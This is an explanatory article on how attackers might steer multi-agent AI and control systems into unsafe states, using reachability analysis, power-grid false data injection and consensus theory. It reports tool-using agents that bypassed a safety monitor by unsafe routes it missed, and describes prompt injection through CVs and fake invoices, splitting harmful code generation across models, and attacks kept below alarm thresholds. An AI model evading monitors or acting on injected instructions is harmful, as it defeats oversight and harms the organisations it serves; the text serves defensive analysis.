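# Can attackers steer multi-agent systems into unsafe states?

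## What does it mean to steer a multi-agent system into an unsafe state?

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect one another through their outputs. An agent here is a program that observes, decides and acts with some independence. Its outputs may reach the others as messages, entries in shared storage, votes in a joint decision or delegated tasks. Examples include networks of trading algorithms, fleets of drones and, most recently, groups of language models that use tools, keep notes and write to each other in ordinary language.

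Developers mostly test such agents one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors tolerable in isolation can compound in a network of agents. They list security among seven factors that can make a group fail. The attacker considered here has limited influence, perhaps over one document or one agent, and wants to move the whole group into a state its designers never intended. How much of the outcome such an attacker can decide is an open question.

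Researchers define a multi-agent system by how its participants interact. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model groups, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count each participant that others can address separately as one agent. Three agents may therefore run on the same model, while a planner, a critic and a checker that all work inside one participant count as a single agent. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) add that agents may hold private information and pursue different goals, and that modern agents often communicate in free-form language instead of a rigid protocol.

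### Three agents in an office

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the everyday example of a company whose HR, IT and finance agents have to coordinate. The HR agent processes new hires, the IT agent sets up their accounts and the finance agent puts them on the payroll. Suppose the HR agent also reads the CVs that applicants send in.

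The joint state of this office is everything that determines what the agents can do next: what each holds in memory, what their shared personnel file contains, which permissions each currently has, and which messages are still in transit. The messages are easy to overlook, but an instruction to start paying someone may sit in the finance agent's queue while all three agents look normal. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how to record the state of a distributed computer system while it runs, and defines the global state as the states of all the processes and all the channels between them. These states have to be recorded consistently. Suppose two processes pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the sender just before it releases the token, and the channel just after, the record shows two tokens, which can never happen in the system itself.

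Someone has to write a policy that defines which joint states are unsafe. Matt Bishop's textbook, as reproduced in Chalmers' lecture notes *Security Policies* (2010), defines a security policy as a statement that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A secure system starts in an authorised state and cannot enter an unauthorised one. If the company's policy is that nobody goes on the payroll until a manager has approved the hire, any joint state with an unapproved person on the payroll is unsafe, however it came about. A badly written welcome email doesn't make a state unsafe, because no policy covers it. Yang and colleagues apply the same rule to research results, counting a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property.

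The policy defines what needs protecting. A threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change, what they want, and which property the defender commits to protecting against them. Without a threat model, "the office is secure" has no definite meaning, since nearly any system fails against someone who controls all of it.

### How a document becomes an instruction

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that Reid and colleagues call scaffolding. Part of this software collects observations, such as the contents of an email, and adds them to the model's input. Another part turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or a payment. The model often runs in a loop in which it writes a plan, takes an action and reads the result. Its memory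 is often just earlier text that the software saves and adds back to the input.

The developer's instructions, the user's request, a CV and a note from another agent all reach the model as text. An attacker can therefore place text in what the model reads and have the model treat it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

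The title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions inside documents, or mark the documents as data. Both help, but David C thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them. With a single agent, an attacker can do at most what that agent's tools allow, but in a group, the attacker may also be able to use the tools of every agent that acts on its messages.

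### A working definition

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe joint states. An attacker steers the system if its actions raise the probability of entering $U$ above what it would have been without them:

$$P(\text{system enters } U \mid \text{attack}) > P(\text{system enters } U \mid \text{no attack}),$$

with the same workload and the same period of time on both sides.

*SGTO-MAS* (2026), which proposes a defence for groups of language models, uses a quantity similar to the left-hand side. Its adversary maximises the probability that the system's response falls in an unsafe set. But the set contains responses, not joint states, so a phantom employee on the payroll could go undetected if the final answer is polite and accurate. The paper also doesn't compare this probability with the probability when there is no attacker. This matters because the unsafe set includes hallucinations, which language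 models produce even when no one is attacking them.

Attack results need to be compared with how often the system fails without an attacker. Suppose ordinary mistakes put an unapproved person on the payroll once in a thousand hiring rounds, and an attacker raises that to five in a thousand. The attacker has steered the system even though almost every attempt fails. Conversely, an attack success rate of 60% (the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success) is much less impressive if the system fails half the time anyway.

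Raising the chance of some failure or other is also the weakest thing an attacker can achieve. Somebody who sends the HR agent five hundred garbled CVs may well produce an unsafe state eventually, with no say in whether it is a phantom employee, a leaked salary or an account with the wrong permissions. It helps to ask four things separately:

- Can the attacker cause a failure?
- Can the attacker choose which failure?
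- Can the attacker choose when it happens?
- Can the attacker make it last?

An attacker controls the *shape* of a failure by choosing which failure occurs. In terms of the definition, this means raising the probability of one particular part of $U$, such as the states in which a named person draws a salary. An attacker controls the *timing* by choosing when the system enters $U$ and how long it stays there. The stay is best counted from the attacker's last action, since an attacker who never stops acting can make many failures last.

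Chandy and Lamport call a property *stable* if, once it holds in some state, it holds in every state the system can reach from there. Their standard example is deadlock, in which every process waits for another, though they concede that a deadlock stops being stable if someone steps in to break it. By contrast, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, model a successful leak as an absorbing state, one with no exit, which the attacker enters after collecting enough fragments to infer the secret. For secrets, then, the relevant state has to include what the attacker knows, which no repair inside the system can change. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise note that revoking stolen credentials limits further misuse but does not "unleak" them.

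### Accidents and single-agent takeovers

Groups of agents also fail without an attacker. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents that each acted rationally settled into an arrangement that harmed the whole system, and that groups converged on a view through social influence and overrode their own experts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model used the new version to answer factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

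Nobody steered the system in that case. But if an attacker could make a safety-critical report pass through eight rewrites instead of one, they could exploit the same decay. The same mechanism can therefore be involved in an accident or an attack, and it is an attack only if someone's deliberate action changed the likelihood of the failure.

Taking over one agent, with no effect through the others, also doesn't count as steering a multi-agent system. If a hidden line in a CV gets the applicant an undeserved high score from the HR agent, and the damage stops there, the attack is a prompt injection against a single agent. It would work the same way without the IT and finance agents. Yang and colleagues call such an effect *inherited* because it stays much the same without the interaction between agents. To steer a multi-agent system, the attacker's influence must pass through at least one further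 agent, or the violated property must concern the group itself, such as the integrity of a vote. The CV attack would meet this definition if the HR agent then told the finance agent that a manager had approved the hire, and the finance agent paid.

### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions. The office examples on the right are illustrations.

| Position | What the attacker controls | In the office |
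|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Documents, websites or services beyond the system's boundary | An applicant who writes a CV |
| Ordinary user | Requests through an authorised interface | An employee who puts questions to the agents |
| Member agent | One or more of the participating agents | Someone who has compromised the IT agent |
| Shared infrastructure | Components that all agents depend on, such as the coordinator, the message router or the shared store | Someone who can edit the personnel file or reroute messages |

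The positions in the table are only roughly in order of increasing power, because an attacker's position does not determine what it can do. One compromised member may only be able to send messages to a neighbour, while another can write to shared memory or delegate tasks to an agent with payment rights. An applicant whose CV reaches an agent with broad permissions may achieve more than an insider who controls an agent with none. Yang and colleagues therefore insist that a threat model state the attacker's capabilities and persistence as well as the starting point, and that it track changes while the system runs, since agents may join, create further agents or hand over authority.

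When several members of a system are under hostile control, security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which they all cooperate as one powerful adversary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think a similar assumption may suit groups of language models, although the coalition can also grow during the attack as it wins over more agents.

The threat model also limits what a defence's test results can show. The adversary in *SGTO-MAS* can inject prompts, poison context and exploit tools, but cannot directly alter the internal trust scores that the defence relies on. An attacker in the infrastructure position might be able to alter those scores, so good results against the *SGTO-MAS* adversary are not evidence that the defence would stop such an attacker.

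### Why safe parts need not form a safe whole

Testing each agent separately is not enough to show that the connected system is secure. Computer scientists have long known that security is not compositional, meaning that secure parts don't always make a secure whole. *Security Policies*, a Cambridge paper with the same title as the Chalmers notes, makes this point and describes security as a property of the whole system. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove a specific case in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*. They study noninterference, roughly the requirement that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. The version they consider, which several practical tools enforce, ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program keeps making progress. Two programs can each satisfy this condition and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

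Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, strips the problem down to three capabilities. One agent has $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and a forbidden capability $f$ becomes available only when $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both present. Write $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything obtainable by starting from the set $A$ and applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

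In the office, $u_1$ could be the power to add a name to the personnel file and $u_2$ the power to pay any name in the file. Each is harmless alone, but together they give $f$, the power to pay anyone. The argument depends on $f$ requiring both. If every capability needed only one predecessor, anything the pair could reach would be reachable by one of the agents alone, so two safe agents would make a safe pair.

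Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation by combination for decades. The paper reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks contain a joint dependency of this kind. That figure measures how often ordinary tasks need two capabilities at once, not how often the combination is dangerous. The theorem also assumes that the two agents pool all their capabilities, whereas real agents share only what their messages and permissions allow. Whether $f$ is in the reachable set (the joint states that some allowed sequence of attacker actions and system responses can produce) therefore has to be checked for each system.

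Experiments with language models show the effect. Patil and colleagues gave each agent one table that was harmless on its own, such as customer numbers and names, customer numbers and purchases, or insurance claims. An attacker who questions the agents in turn and joins the answers can learn that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The test set had 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive inference to protect and some benign. When the agents used only ordinary step-by-step reasoning to decide what to disclose, the attacker succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive scenarios. That rate is close to an upper bound, because the experimenters gave the attacker a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask them for.

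*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an attack whose two pieces combine inside the system. One piece is in a user's query and the other is in a compromised agent. Each can look benign, and harm follows only when routing brings them together at the same agent. Optimising the prompts substantially raised the success rate without any change to the client agents or the routing logic. Some communication structures made the attack reliable and others hid it, so auditing one layout may reveal little about another.

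Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues in which an adversary split the job of producing vulnerable code between two models. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while Llama 2 70B was weaker and the adversary had removed its safeguards. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, and either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model that refuses harmful requests can still contribute to harm when combined with another model. It is weaker evidence about steering, because the adversary assembled the pair and didn't have to redirect a system that someone else controlled.

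Part of the reason is that a test of one agent covers the inputs the tester thought of, but in a group, an agent's inputs come from the other agents. Reid and colleagues add that each agent sees only part of the picture, and that a language-model agent typically accepts as a premise another agent's faulty output that a human might have questioned. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) make the general claim in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole".

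Non-composition means that individually safe agents are not guaranteed to form a safe group, but it does not imply that any given group will fail. Interaction can even help, since several agents voting on a decision may correct one another's errors, as Reid and colleagues note. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture can raise or lower the risk, depending on the models, the roles and the property at stake.

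## How do analysts work out which unsafe states an attacker can reach?

Because safe agents can form an unsafe group, analysts have to examine the connected system to work out which unsafe states an attacker could reach. Security researchers have long done this for ordinary programs, where attackers use bugs to make software do things its developers never planned. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien (2017) turned the unwritten knowledge of people who build such attacks into definitions precise enough to use in proofs.

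### Weird machines

Dullien's definitions start from the software the developer meant to write, called the intended finite-state machine. It has a set of states and a rule that gives the next state for every input. The running example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who submits a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The developer writes a program that emulates this machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory has far more possible configurations than the intended machine has states.

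Some of these configurations represent an intended state, and some occur briefly during transitions between intended states. All the others are weird states. A programming mistake or hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The program then keeps running, applying code written for valid data to data that has no meaning in the intended design. Each further input still changes the memory in a definite way, so an attacker can use inputs as instructions for an unintended computer, called the weird machine. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk.

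In this account, an attacker exploits a program by bringing it into a suitable intended state, moving it from there into a weird state, and then choosing inputs that make it violate a security property. Corrupting memory counts as exploitation only if the property also fails. For the password server, the property is that an attacker who makes $n$ attempts has at most an $n/2^{32}$ chance of getting someone else's secret, which is no better than guessing.

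Dullien wrote the server in two ways and let the attacker pause it once and flip any single bit of memory outside a few protected cells. One version stores its pairs in linked lists, where each record holds the address of the next. Changing one address makes the program read a record from the wrong starting point, and the attacker can then extract the secret with a few more inputs. The other version stores its pairs in a plain array. An ordinary user without the bit flip could imitate anything the attacker achieves against this version, with at most 10,000 extra interactions. The bit flip therefore gives the attacker a negligible advantage, since there are over four billion possible passwords. Two programs with the same intended behaviour can thus differ greatly in which unsafe states the same attacker can reach.

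This analysis is hard to repeat for language-model agents. Nobody writes down what a planning agent should do with every possible email, so there is no intended machine to compare it with and no exact line between intended and weird states. A security policy is a partial substitute, because it marks some joint states as unauthorised without describing correct behaviour everywhere else. But an attacker may not need a bug, because the group can reach an unauthorised state by applying steps its developers intended to material they did not intend those steps to handle.

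Agents also respond probabilistically. A language model may follow an injected instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Although the password property is a statement about probability, the server itself always does the same thing given the same input and state, so an attacker can test an attack on a copy first. Dartmouth notes that researchers soon extended "weird machine" to cover influencing a target's state either reliably or probabilistically, and only this broader sense fits agents.

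### Computing the reachable set

The part that carries over best is the habit of treating inputs as moves and asking where a sequence of them can lead. Let $s_0$ be the starting joint state, and write $s \to s'$ if one attacker action or one system response can turn $s$ into $s'$. Then build up the reachable set in rounds:

$$R_0=\{s_0\},\qquad R_{k+1}=R_k\cup\{s' : s\to s' \text{ for some } s\in R_k\}.$$

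The set of reachable states is complete when a round adds no new ones. If the set contains an unsafe state, the steps that led there form an attack. Otherwise, the attacker cannot succeed within the model.

Suppose a company uses three agents. A reader files incoming invoices in a shared memory, a planner decides which ones to approve, and a payment agent sends the money. Company policy requires a manager's agreement for every payment. An outsider sends an invoice for work that nobody did and includes a false statement that a manager has agreed to pay it. Because no manager has agreed, any state in which the company has paid this invoice is unsafe.

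Three yes/no facts describe this invoice: whether the hostile text is in memory, whether an approval is on record, and whether the payment agent has sent the money. Write them as three digits, so that 110 means hostile text, approval and no payment yet. The system has three rules:

- The reader files any document that arrives in the invoice mailbox, which changes the first digit to 1.
- The planner records an approval if a note in memory reports a manager's agreement. For this invoice only the hostile text does, so the second digit can change to 1 only when the first is already 1.
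- The payment agent pays if an approval is on record, so the third digit can change to 1 only when the second is 1.

| State | Hostile text in memory | Approval on record | Payment sent | Possible next states | Reachable from 000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 100 | start |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 110 | after 1 step |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 110, 011 | no |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 101 | no |
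| 110 | yes | yes | no | 111 | after 2 steps |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 111 | no |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 111 | no |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | none | after 3 steps |

The first three rounds give $R_1=\{000,100\}$, $R_2=\{000,100,110\}$ and $R_3=\{000,100,110,111\}$, and the fourth adds no new states. Four of the eight states are unsafe, but the attacker can reach only one, 111, by the path 000 → 100 → 110 → 111. If the outsider never sends the invoice, the system stays in 000.

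Every local check passes. The reader confirms that the document came through the invoice mailbox, the planner confirms that the note came from the reader and contains a report of a manager's agreement, and the payment agent confirms that the planner recorded an approval. No agent checks whether the reported agreement came from a manager. If the planner accepted agreement only from a manager's own account, the step from 100 to 110 would be removed, and the reachable set would shrink to two harmless states.

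Small changes to the rules can also enlarge the set of reachable states. Suppose the company clears the shared memory every night, so that the first digit can return to 0. State 110 then leads to 010, because deleting the text doesn't withdraw the approval, and the payment agent can move the system from there to 011. State 011 has an approval, a payment and no hostile text, so an auditor who looks only at these three facts can't tell the attack from a genuine invoice. The model would need a fourth fact recording the approval's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it passed through.

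Reachability also leaves out how often the attack works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader files the text intact 90% of the time, the planner acts on it 30% of the time and the payment agent pays 95% of the time. One invoice succeeds with probability $0.9\times0.3\times0.95\approx 0.26$. An attacker can still use a path that usually fails if they can repeat the attempt. Sending ten invoices gives about a 95% chance of at least one payment if the attempts are independent. They may well not be, since a planner that rejects one version of the text could reject all similar ones.

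Listing states by hand quickly becomes impractical, since thirty yes/no facts already give more than a billion combinations. Spera's closure calculation avoids this growth for capabilities, needing at most one round per capability, because it assumes that an agent never loses a capability. But approvals expire and companies delete memories, so an analysis of joint states generally has to track combinations. Analysts also can't generally avoid the problem by checking each agent separately. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the decomposition methods that help with many single-agent systems don't generally extend to multi-agent systems, because the property to be checked depends on several agents at once.

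### False readings from a power grid

Control engineers study the same problem with continuous quantities such as voltage and temperature. They can't list the states, but they often have equations for how the system behaves, which language-model developers lack.

The best-known case is the power grid. A control centre cannot observe the whole state of a grid directly, so it estimates the state from meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the standard linear approximation

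$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $x$ is the true state (voltage angles at the nodes of the grid), $z$ is the list of meter readings, $e$ is measurement error and the matrix $H$ encodes how the grid is wired. The control centre calculates the estimate

$$\hat{x}=(H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz,$$

in which $W$ gives the more precise meters more weight. It then compares the actual readings with those the estimate implies, and software raises an alarm if the residual $\lVert z-H\hat{x}\rVert$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The idea is that a bad reading will disagree with the good ones.

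An attacker who adds false data $a$ to the readings can choose $a=Hc$ for any vector $c$. The estimate then becomes $\hat{x}+c$, and the residual is

$$\lVert z+Hc-H(\hat{x}+c)\rVert=\lVert z-H\hat{x}\rVert,$$

exactly what it was before. The false readings agree with one another because together they describe a grid that could exist.

A small example is a grid with a reference node and two others, whose angles are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Three meters measure the power flows on the lines, which in convenient units are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Suppose the true angles are 5 and 3, there is no noise, the meters have equal weight and the alarm threshold is 1.

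| False data | Readings | Estimated angles | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 0 | no |
| Add 3 to the first meter | 8, 3, 2 | 7, 4 | 1.73 | yes |
| Add 1.5 to the first meter | 6.5, 3, 2 | 6, 3.5 | 0.87 | no |
| Add 3 to the first and third meters | 8, 3, 5 | 8, 3 | 0 | no |

With the first and third meters, the attacker can give $x_1$ any false value without changing the residual. With only the first meter, the attacker has to stay within the tolerance that the threshold leaves for ordinary measurement error. Liu and colleagues derive a bound for this second kind of attack, which in the example limits the total error in the estimate to about 1.29. They also prove that if there are $m$ meters and $n$ state variables, an attacker who controls any more than $m-n$ meters can always make some undetectable attack. Here $m-n=1$, so any two meters are enough, but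 the attacker's options depend on which two. The first and second meters together, for example, only allow an undetectable shift of both angles by the same amount.

Real grids have many more meters, and most ways of falsifying them would trigger the alarm. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) reports that on a standard 14-node test grid with 54 measurements, undetectable attacks occupy 13 of the 54 dimensions. But an attacker doesn't need to control many meters. In simulations on a 300-node grid, Liu and colleagues found that forcing a chosen error into one state variable usually took 10 of the 1,122 meters. When they gave the attacker a random 30% of the meters, at least one undetectable attack was possible in roughly 60% of trials on that grid, but in only about 10% on a 118-node grid.

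All this assumes the attacker knows $H$, which changes with maintenance and outages and is closely guarded by power companies. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) treats this secrecy as the main obstacle, and studies "blind" attacks, in which the attacker tries to recover the necessary information from past measurements. The linear model is also an approximation. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), the nonlinear equations of a real grid help the operator detect false data, although an attacker who knows the estimated state can still avoid detection.

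A false estimate changes the control centre's picture of the grid, but the grid itself only moves towards an unsafe state if someone acts on that picture, for example by changing a generator's output. Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators might spot the anomaly before anyone acts. Similarly, in the payment example, the hostile text had no effect until the planner used it.

### Staying below the alarm over time

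Many control systems act on their estimates automatically, and then small undetected errors can accumulate. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, analyse a controller that predicts each sensor reading and compares the prediction with what arrives. If $r_k$ is the difference at step $k$ and $\Sigma$ describes how much such differences normally vary, the detector raises an alarm when

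$$r_k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r_k>\alpha.$$

An attacker who can falsify the readings keeps this quantity at or below $\alpha$ and uses whatever room is left. For a single state variable without noise, their equation for the estimation error simplifies to

$$e_{k+1}=f\,e_k+d_k,\qquad |d_k|\le D,$$

where $D$ is the largest push that causes no alarm and $f$ measures whether a deviation shrinks or grows when left alone. If $f=0.8$ and $D=1$, an attacker who pushes as hard as possible at every step can bring the error close to $D/(1-f)=5$ but never beyond it. If $f=1.1$, the error is about 16 after ten steps and 57 after twenty, and it keeps growing. The alarm threshold is the same in both cases. How far the attacker gets depends mostly on whether the underlying system is stable.

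Noise makes any such detector raise occasional false alarms, so a complete absence of alarms could look odd. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also consider hidden attacks, which cause alarms at exactly the normal rate. During these alarms the attacker can falsify readings by any amount, so strictly speaking the reachable set is the whole state space. To get a finite region, analysts cut off the largest, rarest values and calculate what the attacker can reach with the rest. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) does this for a series of cut-offs and shows how engineers can shrink the regions by retuning the part of the controller that estimates the state.

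*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2018) proposes the volume of the stealthily reachable set, the states an attacker can drive the system into without being detected, as a security metric. Engineers can use it to compare how much potential damage each group of compromised sensors adds. The exact set is usually too hard to calculate, so *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) computes an ellipsoid that is guaranteed to contain it. If the ellipsoid doesn't touch the unsafe region, no attack covered by the model can get there undetected. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie in a part of the ellipsoid that no undetected attack can reach.

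Analysts deliberately assume a very strong attacker in these calculations. Hashemi and colleagues let the attacker know the whole model and read and alter every sensor, which they compare to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. A system that survives such an attacker will survive weaker ones. But a large reachable set doesn't predict what a typical intruder would manage, because a weaker attacker may not be able to reach all of it.

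### Following an attack from entry to consequence

Groups of language models have neither equations like these nor a short list of states, so analysts mostly trace individual attacks. Yang and colleagues describe each attack by the attacker's starting position, the interactions its influence passes through and the security failure at the end. They distinguish six kinds of interaction: admission into the system, messages between agents, stored state, transfers of authority, group decisions, and monitoring or intervention. The fake invoice starts as outside content, passes through admission and stored state, and ends in an authorisation failure when the payment agent uses its authority because of the planner's approval.

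Yang and colleagues' running example is an attack in which outside content enters the system and trusted agents relay it to an agent allowed to run code or send email. Each handover looks valid to the agent that receives it. The violation becomes clear only when an analyst traces the request's origin and the authority behind it along the whole path. This trace shows where the influence went, but Yang and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish which interaction caused the harm.

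A trace also covers only one path, and blocking that path may leave others open. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a case in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions by tool-using agents. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they turned to unsafe routes that the monitor missed. No attacker was steering these agents, and one who deliberately searched for another route would presumably be at least as likely to find it.

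Some paths to an unsafe state may contain no step that looks wrong, even in hindsight. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) considers teams of drones designed to tolerate noise, delays and lost messages. An adversary could keep each disturbance within that tolerance and time it for moments when the team replans or hands over a task. Each drone would go on working normally while the drones' assumptions about one another gradually stopped matching, until two drones came too close together or an area went uncovered. This spreads the below-the-alarm attack over several agents. It is a position paper with no experiments, so we don't yet know how far such an attacker could get.

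### What model checking can establish

Model checking covers all the paths at once. An analyst writes a formal model of the system and a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no payment ever happens before a manager agrees". A program then explores every state the model can reach. If the property fails, the program returns a sequence of steps that breaks it. For the invoice, that sequence would be the path from 000 to 111.

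*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) applies this to a factory where language models help assign work to machines. Before the factory begins work, the software combines a model of the production plan, which covers the joint states of all the machines, with a model that tracks whether a safety rule still holds. It then searches the combinations from the starting state and rejects the plan if any path ends in a violation.

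Nobody can write a faithful model of the language model itself, so *AgentVerify*, as *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes it, treats the language model as a black box that may return any permitted answer. The surrounding software determines which answers are permitted and what happens after each, and that part is finite and checkable. A proof of this kind, where it applies, holds whatever text the attacker injects. But it also counts every permitted mistake as possible, however unlikely. If the planner is allowed to approve an invoice, the checker counts approval of a fake one as possible, whether that happens every time or once in a million runs.

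An attacker may also be able to reach a state without being able to force it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes alternating-time temporal logic, an established notation for what a coalition of agents can bring about. Analysts can use it to ask whether the attacker can guarantee an outcome whatever the other agents do. The outsider with the fake invoice can guarantee state 100, because the reader files everything, but not 111 if the planner is free to refuse. Most attacks on language models are probably like the second case, where the outcome is possible but the attacker can't force it, and only probabilities can describe them. Yet Dantas and colleagues found just one study among their 38 that rested on probabilistic methods. Estimating the probabilities from ordinary traffic wouldn't be enough, because an attacker chooses inputs that make unlikely responses more likely.

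A proof is also useful only if it proves the right property. Suppose someone writes the company's rule for the model checker as "no payment without an approval on record". Every reachable state in the invoice table satisfies that, including the one in which the fraud has succeeded. This mistake is easy to make, and automating the translation doesn't yet prevent it. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, so the exact figures may change, but they regard specification as the main bottleneck.

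Most methods in that review that check a system before it runs need a finite workflow defined in advance. That suits a factory line or a fixed chain of reader, planner and payment agents. If the planner can recruit a new agent or connect a new tool during the run, the system can enter states that were not in the model, so the proof does not cover them.

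## What can an attacker do by delaying messages or controlling some members?

A proof that covers every path through a system also has to cover every order in which messages can arrive. An attacker may control that order without reading or changing any messages, for example by slowing down part of the network. Another attacker may control some members and make them lie. In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out how each kind of attacker can affect a group that has to agree on something, and researchers have recently begun to test those results on groups of language models.

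### Delaying a decision forever

Suppose a coordinator collects votes on a payment from three agents. A and B vote yes, and C votes no. The coordinator can't wait for all three votes, because one of the agents may have crashed, so it uses the first two to arrive and pays only if both are yes. The payment therefore goes through only if C's vote arrives last. An attacker who controls the order of delivery can choose the outcome without changing any votes.

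Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, call a state *bivalent* if either decision is still possible, as it is here before any votes arrive. They prove that control over delivery can also prevent a decision. In their theorem, a group of processes must agree on 0 or 1, even if any one of them crashes. The processes are deterministic, so the same memory and the same message always produce the same response. The network eventually delivers every message exactly once, but with no limit on the delay. The processes have no synchronised clocks and can't tell a crashed process from a slow one. Computer scientists usually picture an adversary, the scheduler, who decides which process acts next and which message it receives.

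The proof begins by showing that some starting state is bivalent. Suppose instead that every starting state fixed the decision. Both decisions are possible, so we could turn a starting state that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1 by changing one process's input at a time. One of these changes would flip the decision. But the protocol has to work even if the process whose input changed crashes before doing anything. In that case, the other processes can run identically from both starting states and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

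From a bivalent state, the scheduler can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and reach another bivalent state. If it couldn't, there would be a point where delivering the message immediately led to one decision and delivering it one step later led to the other. This is impossible if the step in between belongs to a process other than the message's recipient, because the order of the two steps then makes no difference. It is also impossible if the step belongs to the recipient, because the other processes must be able to decide while the recipient stays silent, and their decision would have to match both outcomes.

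The scheduler can therefore take the processes in turn and deliver the oldest message waiting for each, keeping the state bivalent throughout. Every message arrives and no process crashes, but the group never decides. The protocol can't avoid this by waiting to hear from every process, because one of them might have crashed.

Under the theorem, every such protocol has at least one endless run, though such runs may be rare. In computer science terms, the attack breaks liveness (the guarantee that the group eventually decides) but not safety (the guarantee that no two processes decide differently). Whether indecision is an unsafe state depends on the policy. It may be harmless for an invoice but dangerous if the agents have to agree on shutting down a reactor. The scheduler in the proof controls every delivery and knows the state of every process, so an attacker who can slow only one connection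 may not be able to keep the group undecided for long.

One way around the theorem is for members to toss coins when they are split, since the scheduler can't foresee the next toss. If each round has at least a one-in-four chance of ending the split, whatever the scheduler does, the chance that the group is still undecided after 20 rounds is at most $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring only that the group decides with probability 1. Language models also respond randomly, but that isn't enough, because nothing guarantees a minimum chance of agreement in each round.

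The other way is to assume a limit on delay. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, calculate how long a receiver must wait. If a message takes at most $\mu$ to create and deliver, and clocks differ by at most $\tau$, a message due to be sent at time $T$ will arrive by $T+\mu+\tau$ on the receiver's clock. If it hasn't arrived by then, the receiver can treat its absence as a fault. An attacker who can delay messages beyond $\mu$, perhaps just by overloading the sender, can therefore make an honest member look faulty.

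### One traitor among three

A member under an attacker's control can do worse than stay silent. It can tell one member one thing and another member the opposite. Engineers call arbitrary behaviour of this kind a Byzantine fault, after the story that Lamport and colleagues use. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

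- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

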